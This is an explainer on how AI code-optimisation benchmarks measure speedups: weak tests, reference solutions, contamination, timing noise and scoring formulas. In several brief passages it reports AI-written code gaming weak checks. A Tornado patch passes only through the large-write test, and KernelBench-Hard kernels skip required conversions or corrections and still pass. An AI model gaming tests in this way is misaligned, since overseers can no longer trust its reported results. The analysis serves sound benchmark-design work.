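A real improvement can go unnoticed when test inputs are small. One ENAMEL task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple, while the reference goes through pairs and looks up the third number in a set. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which gives at most 20 triples or 14 pairs, so both versions finish almost instantly. With 1,000 numbers and no triple that adds up to zero, the ordinary version would check about 166 million triples and the reference about 500,000 pairs.

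Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests. One agent wrote the tests, another diagnosed any that failed on the ordinary solution, and a third repaired them. The researchers ran two versions of this system, one with DeepSeek-V3.1 and one with GPT-4o, on 1,345 tasks. These were all the tasks without a significant difference, except for 99 already known to contain no real improvement.

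| Benchmark | Source of the faster solution | Significantly faster on the original tests | Remaining tasks where new tests showed a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAMEL | optimised by hand | 6.7% | 59–62% |
| EvalPerf | optimised by hand | 13.6% | 38–39% |
| Mercury | fast LeetCode submissions | 4.3% | 18–19% |
| EffiBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.6% | 18–20% |
| All four | | 6.1% | 24–25% |

The new tests detected an improvement in about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks. Many of the other tasks may have no improvement to detect, because nobody had inspected 1,136 of the 1,345 by hand. Among the 209 references with a confirmed improvement, the tests detected it in 45% to 49%. These percentages are minimums, since the generated tests sometimes called the wrong function.

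The hand-optimised references did much better than the others on the new tests. This suggests they contain more real improvements, but the benchmarks also use different problems, and large inputs are easier to write for some problems than for others.

Weak tests also hide differences between models. On the original tests, code from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was significantly faster than the ordinary solution in 5%, 6% and 10% of tasks, respectively. On the new tests, the figures were about 17%, 26% and 45%.

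These results don't carry over directly to repository benchmarks, because GSO and SWE-Perf keep a reference only if it runs faster in the tests. That check would have removed most of the tasks in these four collections. The next section covers whether such a reference stays faster on a different machine.

### What a reference proves

If a correct reference finishes in 2 seconds, the best possible time on that workload and machine is 2 seconds or less, but we can't work out from the reference how much less. A speedup ratio of 1 means that the candidate is as fast as the reference, and the best possible program could be much faster than both.

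In a GSO task from the image library Pillow, OpenAI's o4-mini found a better algorithm than the expert for counting the frames in a TIFF file. The original code loaded the frames one after another, and according to Shetty and colleagues its running time grew with the square of the number of frames. The expert added a simple check. o4-mini used the structure of the file, in which each frame has a directory that ends with the address of the next directory. Its patch reads the two-byte number of entries in a directory, skips the entries, reads the four-byte address that follows, and repeats until the address is zero. The patch reads six bytes per frame, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of frames. The test images had between one and five frames, so the measured gain probably came mainly from no longer loading the frames.

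In a pandas task, the model's advantage is less clear. The original code collected its results in an array with room for 10,000 items and added room for 10,000 more whenever it filled up, copying everything each time. Reaching 300,000 items this way means copying about 4.35 million. The expert's version multiplies the array's size instead, and if the size doubles each time, the number of items copied falls to 310,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patch counts the results first and creates an array of exactly the right size, so it copies nothing, but it has to go through the data several times and the expert's change is simpler. Both sped up the code considerably, and the model's version also saves memory.

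A candidate can match the reference on the tests and still be the weaker optimisation. For Tornado, a Python networking library, the expert redesigned the buffer that holds outgoing data. o4-mini only added a shortcut for writing when the connection is idle, which was enough to pass because the test made large writes. Shetty and colleagues say the shortcut doesn't help with small writes or with several writes in quick succession.

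### Could the model have seen the reference?

The repository benchmarks' reference solutions are public, and a library's current version usually still contains them. If a model was trained on code from GitHub, its training data may therefore include the expert's patch. LeetCode solutions are also easy to find online. AlgoTune is less exposed to this problem because a model that reproduces the library's code scores only 1, although it might reproduce a faster method from elsewhere in its training data.

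Shetty and colleagues give two reasons not to worry that models solve GSO tasks by recalling the expert's patch. First, the models they tested did badly, with none solving more than 5% of tasks on the first attempt, though this argument weakens as scores rise. Second, a model whose patch is much faster than the expert's must have done more than recall it.

A copy of the expert's patch can't be much faster than the patch itself, but most of GSO's scoring doesn't depend on beating the expert. A solution passes if it reaches 95% of the expert's speed, so an exact copy passes, and the headline score doesn't separate copies from original work. A model could also beat the expert's patch by recalling a later version of the library in which someone had improved the function again, or by using a shortcut that works only on the tests.

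Even the Pillow patch may draw partly on memory. The widely used C library libtiff counts frames by following the same chain of addresses, so o4-mini may have known the method without having seen it in Pillow. Human programmers also reuse methods they have read about, and applying one in a new place is a useful skill. But we can't tell from a speedup alone whether a model did that or reproduced the answer to the task.

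To get some idea of how much partial recall would help, we can look at an experiment in which the team gave o4-mini written plans based on the expert patches, listing the files to edit and describing the changes. The model still solved only 5.7% of tasks on the first attempt. Remembering the expert's strategy would therefore have done little for o4-mini, which had particular trouble with low-level code. A model that programs better could make more use of the same plans, and one that remembered the patch line by line could reproduce it with almost no programming.

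A benchmark team could look for contamination more directly by comparing scores on commits made before and after a model's training data ends, or by measuring how closely the model's patches resemble the expert's. It could also keep the reference solutions secret, but then outsiders couldn't check how good they are.

### Measuring against the hardware instead

For GPU kernels, there is a target that nobody has to program. A processor can do only so many calculations and move only so many bytes per second, which gives a minimum running time:

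minimum time = max(calculations ÷ peak calculation rate, bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time. This is the roofline model, and NVIDIA calls the resulting time the "speed of light".

The NVIDIA A40, for example, can do at most 37.4 trillion fp32 calculations and move at most 696 billion bytes per second, according to *CUDABench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the roofline in its scores. Adding two arrays of 100 million fp32 numbers takes 100 million calculations, which the GPU could do in about 0.003 milliseconds. But it also has to read both arrays and write the result, 1.2 billion bytes in all, which takes at least 1.7 milliseconds however fast the arithmetic is.

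Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, apply this to 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. For a candidate with running time T, a scoring baseline with time B and a hardware limit L, the score is

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A candidate as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline time B is 100 and the limit L is 50, a time of 75 scores 50/75, or about 0.67.

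They found almost no correlation (r = 0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. A kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the minimum time, if PyTorch's version was very slow. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between their score and how much of the gap between PyTorch and the limit a kernel closes. This is much weaker evidence for the score than it appears, because the two measures have to rise together. When PyTorch is the baseline and a kernel closes a share h of the gap, the score simplifies to 1/(2 − h).

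The score still needs a baseline, which comes from AI agents rather than a human expert. The agents optimised the PyTorch code over several rounds, and the team kept the fastest valid version for each problem but did not publish it. Measured against PyTorch, the agents' kernels had a median score of 0.732, which means closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. The same kernels would now score 0.5 because they are the baseline. The limit stays fixed, but the rest of the scale shifts whenever the team adopts a faster baseline.

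### How reliable is the limit?

NVIDIA calculates its limits with a tool that Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe in *SOLAR*. In the current version, a language model translates the program into simple loops, and the tool runs these to check that they give the same output as the original. Ordinary code then counts the calculations and bytes. When Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for the limits, it was right on 83% of KernelBench tasks, but on only 28 of the 70 in the two most complex levels. They have not seen a kernel beat one of their tool's limits. But they acknowledge that a wrong translation can pass if the sampled inputs don't expose the error, a weakness that tests of candidates share.

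The calculated limit can be too strict or too generous. It can be too strict if it assumes that all the data a GPU needs will fit in its small, fast on-chip memory. Allowing for the memory's actual size raised some of Huang and colleagues' minimum times by up to a factor of 10. A limit calculated for fp32 can be too generous because a kernel using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers can beat it, as *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out. Lin and colleagues' limits can also be too generous because they depend only on array shapes, so they miss savings that are possible when many values are repeated.

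The limit also assumes a particular way of doing the calculation. Suppose a program multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and then multiplies the result by a vector x. This takes about a billion multiplications. Calculating Bx first and then multiplying by A takes 2 million and gives the same answer, apart from rounding. A kernel that used the second method could easily beat a limit based on the first. Huang and colleagues found a reordering of this kind that halves the arithmetic in one of DeepSeek's attention layers. A kernel that beats the limit may therefore use a better algorithm, or it may be cheating, so Lin and colleagues treat every such case as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

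*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) uses a simpler score, the fraction of the GPU's peak calculation rate or memory bandwidth that a kernel achieves. Arledge explains in a funding proposal on Manifund that with this score "a slow reference can't make anyone look good".

Two of the original seven problems show that a benchmark with a hardware target still needs a good checker. One requires a matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format, but kernels that use 16-bit numbers instead reach 80% to 90% of the peak without doing the required conversion. The other requires a softmax that corrects for rounding errors as it adds. A kernel that leaves out the correction passes the check and runs about twice as fast, because the test inputs are never extreme enough to reveal the error.

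A theoretical limit may also be impossible to reach. In KernelQuest, a set of 100 GPU tasks from the company Turing, each target is instead the speedup that an engineer's kernel has already achieved on the same GPU with the same harness. The two kinds of target are most informative together. If the engineer's kernel takes 2 milliseconds and a sound hardware limit is 0.5 milliseconds, a candidate that also takes 2 milliseconds has matched the expert and could be made at most four times faster.

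For the repository benchmarks, an expert's patch is still the only practical target. The roofline formula doesn't account for memory allocation, Python objects or the data, all of which affect how long pandas takes to group a table.

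## How is running time measured reliably?

Every speedup is one running time divided by another, and running times vary even when the code doesn't. Chen and colleagues and Le and colleagues name several causes:

- The operating system shares the processor among many programs and may pause one to run another.
- Processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. A program runs faster if its data happens to be there already.
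- Programs on the same machine compete for access to main memory, even if each has its own processor cores.
- Processors have different designs, so a change that helps a lot on one may do little on another.

The settings used to run a program can affect its running time more than the code does. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 complete scientific programs, describes an AI-written version of the fluid simulator Palabos. By default, the program set its number of threads from the host machine's 192 processors, although its container could use only a few of them. It took 11 minutes with this default and 1.5 seconds with four threads.

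### Standard precautions

Benchmark teams first try to keep conditions constant. Ma and colleagues build each SWE-fficiency container in advance, so no software is installing when timing starts. Several evaluations run at once on one machine. Each has its own processor cores, uses the memory bank attached to those cores and is limited to 16 GB of memory. The software that manages the containers runs on separate cores.

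Most harnesses also warm up the code before timing it, because the first call may load libraries and fill caches. Warming up hides any improvement in start-up time, so it suits some workloads better than others. Accelerate Bench includes start-up and library loading in its times, so a candidate that reduces them gets credit.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the remaining random error. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so four times as many runs halve it. Le and colleagues cite a common recommendation of at least 30 runs, whereas ENAMEL uses six. Repetition doesn't help with a disturbance that affects only one version. If the harness timed all the baseline runs first and another job then started on the machine, the candidate would look slower than it is. Accelerate Bench therefore alternates between baseline and candidate runs.

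Comparing a program with itself shows how much error a harness introduces, because the speedup should be exactly 1. When Accelerate Bench applied this check to all 32 programs, 27 results were within 2% of 1. The full range was 0.923 to 1.017, so one unchanged program appeared to slow down by nearly 8%.

The team also evaluated 173 finished submissions from two AI agents twice more. For both agents, the overall score, the average percentage of running time saved, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between evaluations. Ten submissions passed the correctness checks in one evaluation and failed them in the other. In seven of these, the numerical error was close to the tolerance.

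### SWE-Perf's minimum gain

In SWE-Perf, He and colleagues give credit only for the part of a gain that a statistical test supports. They use the same procedure to select tasks and to score candidates:

1. Run three of the performance tests as a warm-up.
2. Time each test 20 times on the baseline and 20 times on the new code.
3. Remove outliers from each set of times.
4. Find the largest gain that is still statistically significant.

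The third step uses quartiles to filter the times. A quarter of the times lie below the first quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the third, Q3. The distance between them is the interquartile range, IQR. The harness keeps times between Q1 − k·IQR and Q3 + k·IQR, with k = 1. The paper prints the upper limit as Q3 − k·IQR, which is a sign error. With k = 1, that limit would equal Q1, and the harness would discard about three quarters of the runs.

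For the fourth step, the harness multiplies every baseline time by (1 − x), as though the old code were already that much faster. It then uses a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, at a significance level of 0.1, to check whether these reduced times are still significantly longer than the new code's. It raises x from 0 in steps of 0.01 and stops at the first failure. The last value that passed is the minimum gain.

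A small example with five runs of each version shows the calculation:

- baseline: 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3 and 14.0 seconds
- new code: 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 seconds

For the baseline, Q1 is 9.9 and Q3 is 10.3, so the IQR is 0.4 and the limits are 9.5 and 10.7. The 14-second run is above the upper limit and is excluded. All five runs of the new code are kept. That leaves 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a baseline run with a run of the new code, and the test counts the pairs in which the baseline is slower. The p-value is the probability of a count at least this high if the two sets of times came from the same distribution.

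| x | Baseline times × (1 − x) | Pairs with a slower baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70, 9.90, 10.10, 10.30 | 20 of 20 | 0.008 |
| 0.17 | 8.05, 8.22, 8.38, 8.55 | 18 of 20 | 0.032 |
| 0.18 | 7.95, 8.12, 8.28, 8.45 | 16 of 20 | 0.095 |
| 0.19 | 7.86, 8.02, 8.18, 8.34 | 13 of 20 | 0.278 |

The minimum gain is 0.18, or 18%. The averages of the remaining times, 10 and 8 seconds, differ by 20%, so the procedure subtracts two percentage points for uncertainty. If the 14-second run had stayed in, the averages would have differed by 26%.

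With 20 runs of each version, the baseline has to be slower in only about 62% of pairs. For bell-shaped data and small gains, the procedure therefore typically deducts a little over 0.4 standard deviations from the measured gain. He and colleagues found that running times had an average standard deviation of about 11% of the mean. At that level of noise, the deduction is nearly 5 percentage points, so a real gain of 5% would often score close to zero. Many of the tests are also very short, averaging 0.28 seconds on the original code, so a brief interruption can have a large effect.

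The noise level also explains why the first screening of tasks required a 30% gain, which is about 2.7 times 11%.

The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty runs in the same container share a processor and may share other conditions, such as where the data sits in memory, so they can agree closely and still differ from runs in another session. A small p-value is therefore good evidence of a difference within one session, but weaker evidence that the difference will appear elsewhere.

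### Rules based on the spread of times

Ma and colleagues use a simpler rule to select tasks for SWE-fficiency. The expert's patch must reduce the mean running time by more than twice the standard deviation of the patched code's running times. If the original code averages 10 seconds and the patched code's times have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the patched code must average less than 9.8 seconds.

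This rule is strict for measurements within a single session. The template for workload scripts uses ten runs. In this example, the average of ten independent runs has a standard error of about 0.03 seconds, so a difference of 0.2 seconds is very unlikely to be chance. But the rule has no minimum gain, so a 2% improvement can qualify if the times are steady enough, and a different processor could easily cancel it out.

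Ma and colleagues tested the stability of the overall score by evaluating the same patches three times on the same type of machine. They report variation of less than 0.5%, although their figures for two of the three AI systems show about 0.6% and 0.7% of the score. The overall score is very repeatable on fixed hardware, but because it combines 498 tasks, it can be stable even if results on individual tasks vary.

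*SWE-Opt* adjusts the number of runs to the amount of noise. It measures each workload in several fresh containers, because times vary between containers as well as within them. In each container, the harness:

1. makes 5 to 12 warm-up calls, stopping early once the standard deviation of the last four times is below 8% of their mean
2. times a batch of calls, usually lasting a few tenths of a second in total, and records the median
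3. repeats this for 5 to 12 batches, stopping early once the 90% confidence interval for the mean is no wider than 10% of the mean

The harness can stop after five batches if the standard deviation of their running times is below about 6.8% of the mean and memory use meets the same condition. A noisier workload gets more batches. There is also a 30-second time limit.

The harness then compares the measured change with the noise. It calculates relative confidence intervals for the baseline and the candidate, both within and between containers, and takes the widest of the four. A change counts only if it is at least twice that width, so if the widest interval is 6% of the mean, the change must be at least 12%. By this standard, 93.1% of the expert patches made the code faster.

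The method saves time on steady workloads, but its confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow. It calculates them with the normal distribution's value of 1.645, whereas the t-distribution, which is usually used for a sample of five, gives 2.13. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough also favours batches that happen to agree. All the measurements come from one laptop, so the intervals don't cover differences between processors.

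### Simulated processors and instruction counts

Some benchmarks time programs in a simulator instead of on real hardware. For PIE, Shypula and colleagues used gem5, which models a processor in detail, and ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label the dataset. A deterministic program always gets the same running time in gem5, so researchers don't need to repeat measurements or remove outliers. *ECO* still used gem5 in 2025 to get times without system noise, although simulation requires more computation.

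Simulated times are repeatable, but a simulator is a simplified model of one processor design, so a program that runs faster in simulation may not run faster on its users' machines. Detailed simulation can also take thousands of times as long as running the program directly. This is manageable for short contest programs but would be hard for the test suites and workloads of a library such as pandas.

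Another approach is to count the instructions that the processor executes, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) did for EvalPerf in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*. Modern processors have built-in counters that a program can read with little overhead. The count hardly changes if the operating system interrupts the program, because the program still executes the same instructions in total.

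The EvalPerf paper evaluated three models on four machines, from a desktop to a 48-core server. The standard deviation of each model's score across the machines was at most 0.4% of its average. GPT-4, for example, scored between 89.9 and 90.7. The scores are stable partly because EvalPerf places each candidate among reference solutions that require substantially different amounts of computation. A small change in a candidate's instruction count therefore seldom changes its score.

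Instruction counts can also serve as a training signal. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method that uses them instead of elapsed time. The method takes the logarithm of the counts because they vary enormously between programs.

But the number of instructions can be a poor guide to speed. Adding up a large table row by row takes about as many instructions as adding it up column by column, but one order may be several times faster because it reads neighbouring memory locations. Splitting a calculation across eight cores can greatly reduce the elapsed time, yet the total number of instructions stays the same or rises slightly. Neither improvement would raise a score based on instruction counts, even though both are common in the libraries that GSO and SWE-fficiency use.

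### Do expert patches stay faster on other machines?

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether timing results carry over to other machines. They measured all 740 expert patches from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, giving 12 replays per patch. Two types had Intel processors and two had AMD. Google had introduced the oldest type in 2019 and the newest in 2025. All four had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory.

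The audit applied two criteria. The looser one was that the expert's patch had to be faster than the baseline in every replay. The stricter one was that the task had to meet the benchmark's own selection rule in every replay:

- GSO: every selected test passes and runs at least 1.2 times as fast as before, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.
- SWE-Perf: every selected test passes and has a minimum gain above 5%.
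- SWE-fficiency: the correctness tests pass and the gain exceeds two standard deviations.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Tasks without a usable result in every replay | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Faster than the baseline in all 12 replays | 91 (89%) | 48 (34%) | 470 (94%) |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays | 39 (38%) | 11 (8%) | 411 (83%) |
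| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% (adjusted score) | −56.0% |
| Median standard deviation across replays, in percentage points | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

SWE-Perf does worst even though its results vary least, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small size of its gains. A measurement error of a few percentage points can make a patch with almost no effect look faster in one replay and slower in the next, while an expert patch that halves the running time still looks faster. In 101 of the 138 SWE-Perf tasks with usable results, the median change was within five percentage points of zero.

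The −0.03% for SWE-Perf is the minimum gain with its sign reversed, whereas for GSO and SWE-fficiency the audit converted measured speedups into percentage changes. The minimum gain already includes the deduction for uncertainty, so a patch that saves a few per cent can score near zero. This deduction may also explain part of SWE-Perf's low variation. As published, the procedure never returns a negative gain, and a patch that scores zero in every replay has a standard deviation of zero, however much its raw times vary.

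The adjustment can't explain the whole result, because every selected test had a minimum gain above 5% when He and colleagues built the benchmark. For a typical task, most of that gain disappeared in the replays. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 5% threshold is too low and that ordinary unit tests often don't put enough load on the improved code, a weakness that the function-level benchmarks share. Selection may have added to the problem, because He and colleagues kept 140 of 1,696 candidate tasks on the basis of measured gains, which favours tests where chance inflated the gain. That inflation is likely to disappear in a second measurement.

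### How strict is a twelve-out-of-twelve rule?

A single failed replay disqualifies a task, so a fairly reliable task can easily fail. If the replays were independent, a task that met its rule 95% of the time would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. At 99%, that rises to 89%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may exclude usable tasks. They chose it so that unstable expert results would not affect their later count of tasks on which models have already matched the expert.

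The criterion is especially strict for GSO, because its rule applies to each test separately. A task with five tests has to clear the threshold 60 times. Even if each test cleared it 99% of the time, independently of the others, the task would pass only 55% of the time. This probably accounts for much of the drop from 91 tasks to 39, since GSO's typical gain is large. In at least 52 GSO tasks, the expert's patch was always faster than the baseline but did not always meet the full rule.

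SWE-Perf also does poorly under the looser criterion. Excluding the two tasks without usable results, 90 expert patches failed to beat the baseline at least once, compared with 7 in GSO and 28 in SWE-fficiency. Changing the audit's strictness would change the count of 11 valid tasks, but not the conclusion that most of SWE-Perf's expert gains are too small to measure reliably.

The totals don't separate chance failures from real differences between processors. A patch that fails one replay on each of several machines probably has a gain close to the threshold. A patch that fails all three rounds on one machine but passes on all the others may depend on a feature of the other processors. The number of passes on each type of machine would help to tell these cases apart.

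A task that fails the strict criterion may still be useful if the expert's patch remains clearly faster than the baseline. But if the expert's advantage is very small, the comparison becomes meaningless because even unchanged code can pass. With a pass mark of 95% of the expert's speed, this would happen whenever the expert's measured speedup fell below about 1.05.

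## How do speedups become a score, and how much does the formula matter?

The formula that combines a benchmark's results into one number determines how much a near miss, a broken patch or an exceptional gain counts.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The expert made the code 5 times as fast in nine of them and 1,000 times as fast in the tenth. Three imaginary models try them all:

- Model A reaches 0.9 times the expert's speed on every task.
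- Model B reaches 1.5 times the expert's speed on six tasks, including the tenth, and breaks the code in the other four.
- Model C matches the expert on nine tasks and breaks the code in the tenth.

If broken code counts as unchanged code, as in SWE-fficiency, its speedup ratio is 1/5 on an ordinary task and 1/1,000 on the tenth.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks at 95% of expert speed or better | 0% | 60% | 90% |
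| Median ratio | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean of ratios | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

C has the highest share of passes, B the highest median and arithmetic mean, and A the highest geometric and harmonic means.

### Counting the tasks that reach a threshold

GSO compares the candidate with the expert on each of a task's n tests and combines the comparisons into one speed, S:

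S = n ÷ Σ (candidate's time on test i ÷ expert's time on test i)

An attempt passes if the code is correct and S is at least p. The benchmark's score is then

Opt_p@K = tasks in which at least one of K attempts passes ÷ all tasks

The headline score, Opt@K, uses p = 0.95. One slow test can make an attempt fail because S is a harmonic mean. In a task with two tests, a candidate that took no time on one would still need at least 47.5% of the expert's speed on the other to pass.

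Lowering p shows where models fall short. At p = 0, the score counts every correct patch. Shetty and colleagues found that Claude 4 scored 70% and o4-mini 45% at this setting with one attempt per task, but both scored below 5% at p = 0.95.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the share of tasks solved by o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from under 5% to over 12%. If every attempt had the same 4% chance on every task, eight attempts would solve about 28%, so the successes probably came mostly from a few easier tasks. o4-mini also did better with several short attempts than with one long one, solving 8.8% of tasks with eight attempts of 50 steps and 2.0% with a single attempt of 400 steps.

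A score with K above 1 assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt, which in GSO means running tests hidden from the model. Ma and colleagues report only single attempts on SWE-fficiency, partly because maintainers can't review several versions of every pull request.

KernelBench's score has a similar form, with PyTorch in place of the expert:

fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p ÷ all tasks

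fast_0 is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast_1 is the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of p. Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's kernels were faster than ordinary PyTorch on 12% of the single-operation tasks, but faster than PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, on 38%. The compiler adds a small overhead to each run, which can outweigh its benefits when a kernel is short.

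A count of wins doesn't show how large they are. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the best models beat PyTorch on 40% to 53% of problems, yet none had an average speedup above 1, because their losses were larger than their wins.

### What an average assumes about use

To include the size of each gain, a benchmark has to average speedups, and the three common means can give very different answers. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a speedup of 0.1 on one test and 1,000 on another:

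- arithmetic mean: (0.1 + 1,000) / 2 = 500.05
- geometric mean: √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10
- harmonic mean: 2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1,000) = 0.2

Whether this candidate saves time depends on how often people run each piece of code. Suppose both tests originally took 10 seconds. The candidate takes 100 seconds on the first and 0.01 seconds on the second. Each mean gives the true overall speedup for a particular pattern of use:

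| Mean | Runs of each test | Total time before | Total time after | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 1 and 1 | 20 s | 100.01 s | 0.2 |
| Geometric | 1 and 100 | 1,010 s | 101 s | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 1 and 10,000 | 100,010 s | 200 s | 500.05 |

The harmonic mean of the speedups is right if every test took the same amount of time before the change, and the arithmetic mean is right if they all take the same amount of time afterwards. The second assumption means that people run code more often the faster it has become.

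The geometric mean doesn't correspond to any fixed pattern of use. In this example it implies 100 runs of the second test, but it would imply a different number for a candidate with different speedups, so it compares the two candidates under different patterns of use. One advantage is that it ranks two candidates the same way whichever version of the code is the baseline.

A single very large speedup can make the arithmetic mean misleading. Liu and colleagues describe a model whose code is half as fast as a rival's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. The arithmetic mean of its speedups over the rival is 1.495. The geometric mean (0.53) and the harmonic mean (about 0.5) nearly agree in this example.

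Shetty and colleagues also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results, but rejected it because the penalty applies to large gains as well as large losses. At a standard setting, a candidate that left one test unchanged and made another 1,000 times as fast would score 0.08, as though it had slowed the code down. They chose the harmonic mean because it is sensitive to slowdowns but barely affected by very large speedups.

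AlgoTune's headline score is also a harmonic mean of the speedups on its 154 tasks, according to Epoch AI. This limits how much a few large speedups can raise the score. If a model left half the tasks unchanged, its score would stay below 2 however fast it made the rest.

None of these benchmarks weights its tasks by how often anyone runs the code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at this question for GPU kernels by profiling seven AI workloads. The kernels that a language model could realistically improve took up between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. If such kernels take up a fraction f of the time and become s times as fast, the whole workload speeds up by

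1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Doubling their speed would therefore make the whole workload between 1.05 and 1.41 times as fast. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matrix multiplication and attention routines that specialists have already tuned take up 80% to 86% of the time. The team estimates a realistic overall gain of about 1% for these networks. For recommendation systems, where the models beat PyTorch on 5 of 12 kernel problems, it projects a gain of 8.6%.

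### How SWE-fficiency averages ratios and scores failures

SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the speedup ratios (SR), with a minimum of 0.001 for each task:

score = N ÷ Σ 1/max(SR, 0.001)

Since broken code counts as unchanged, its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup, again with a minimum of 0.001. The penalty for breaking the code therefore depends on the expert's speedup. A broken candidate gets 0.8 if the expert's speedup was 1.25, and 0.001 if it was 1,000 or more. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000.

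Every task adds 1/SR to the bottom of the fraction, and a larger total means a lower score:

| Speedup ratio | Amount added | Compared with matching the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | +99 |
| 0.001 or less | 1,000 | +999 |

Beating the expert can save at most 1, while a bad failure can cost 999. Suppose a model matches the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hits the minimum on the last one. Its score is

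498 ÷ (497 + 1,000) = 498/1,497 = 0.33

Even if the model's code for the other 497 tasks took no time to run, its score would be only 498/1,000, or 0.50. Its pass rate would be 99.8%.

A submission that changed nothing would score 1 divided by the average expert speedup, with each speedup capped at 1,000. In the ten-task example, it would score 0.0096, while Model C, which matched the expert on nine of the ten tasks, scores 0.0099.

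A harmonic mean of speedup ratios weights workloads as if each took the same total time with the expert's code, so this result is correct for users who fit that pattern, absurd as it looks. Suppose two workloads each take 10 seconds, and the expert cuts them to 5 seconds and 0.01 seconds. A candidate matches the expert on the first and leaves the second unchanged. Running each once takes 5.01 seconds with the expert's code and 15 seconds with the candidate's, a ratio of 0.33. SWE-fficiency's formula gives 2/1,001, or 0.002, which is correct for someone who runs the second workload 500 times as often as the first. Some pandas users may well do that, but the benchmark has no data on whether they do.

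### Scores that place a candidate among other solutions

Function-level benchmarks often have many solutions to each task, so they can score a candidate by where it falls among them. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, introduced a score called Beyond. For a candidate with running time t:

score = (slowest − t) ÷ (slowest − fastest)

Here "slowest" and "fastest" are the running times of the slowest and fastest solutions collected from LeetCode for each task, with an average of 18.4 solutions per task. The formula replaces any time outside this range with the nearest limit, so scores run from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores 0, and Beyond is the average score over all tasks and attempts. The leading models in the paper solved about 65% of the tasks but scored below 50% on Beyond.

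The paper describes Beyond as a percentile, but the formula measures where a candidate's runtime falls between the slowest and fastest collected solutions, not how many of them it beats. Suppose the collected solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,100 milliseconds. A candidate that takes 200 milliseconds beats only one of the five, yet it scores (1,100 − 200)/1,000 = 0.9. A single very slow LeetCode submission can therefore give almost any candidate a high score.

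EvalPerf's differential performance score compares a candidate's speed with that of correct solutions that Liu and colleagues collected from 21 open language models. They sorted these solutions into groups of similar speed and used the slowest in each group as its reference. To score a candidate, they find the fastest group whose reference it beats, then take the percentage of all solutions that are in that group or a slower one. If the groups contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the solutions, from slowest to fastest, a candidate that beats only the references of the two slowest groups scores 70. A second version of the score counts groups instead of solutions, so the same candidate scores 2/4, or 50.

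A score of 80 therefore means the code is at least about as fast as 80% of what those models wrote, which could still be far from the best possible. The average also covers only the tasks a model solved, so a model that solves a few tasks with fast code can outscore one that solves them all with slightly slower code. The EvalPerf leaderboard reduces this problem by comparing models in pairs. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) explains that each comparison uses only the tasks both models solved, and that the leaderboard ranks models by how many comparisons they win.

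ENAMEL deals with programs that never finish. A harness stops a program at a time limit, and if it recorded the limit as the running time, an endless loop would look merely slow. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, avoid this with a score that reaches zero at the limit. With a time limit L, a candidate time t and an expert time e:

score = max(0, L − t) ÷ (L − e)

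The score uses the longest running time at each level of input size, so it reflects the worst case. If the limit is 2 seconds and the expert takes 1 second, a candidate that takes 1.5 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 0.5 seconds scores 1.5. The harness scores several levels this way and averages the results, giving harder levels more weight. In a task to compute Fibonacci numbers, the inputs range from the 10th number to the 10,000th, because a single large input would make nearly every program time out and hide the differences between them.

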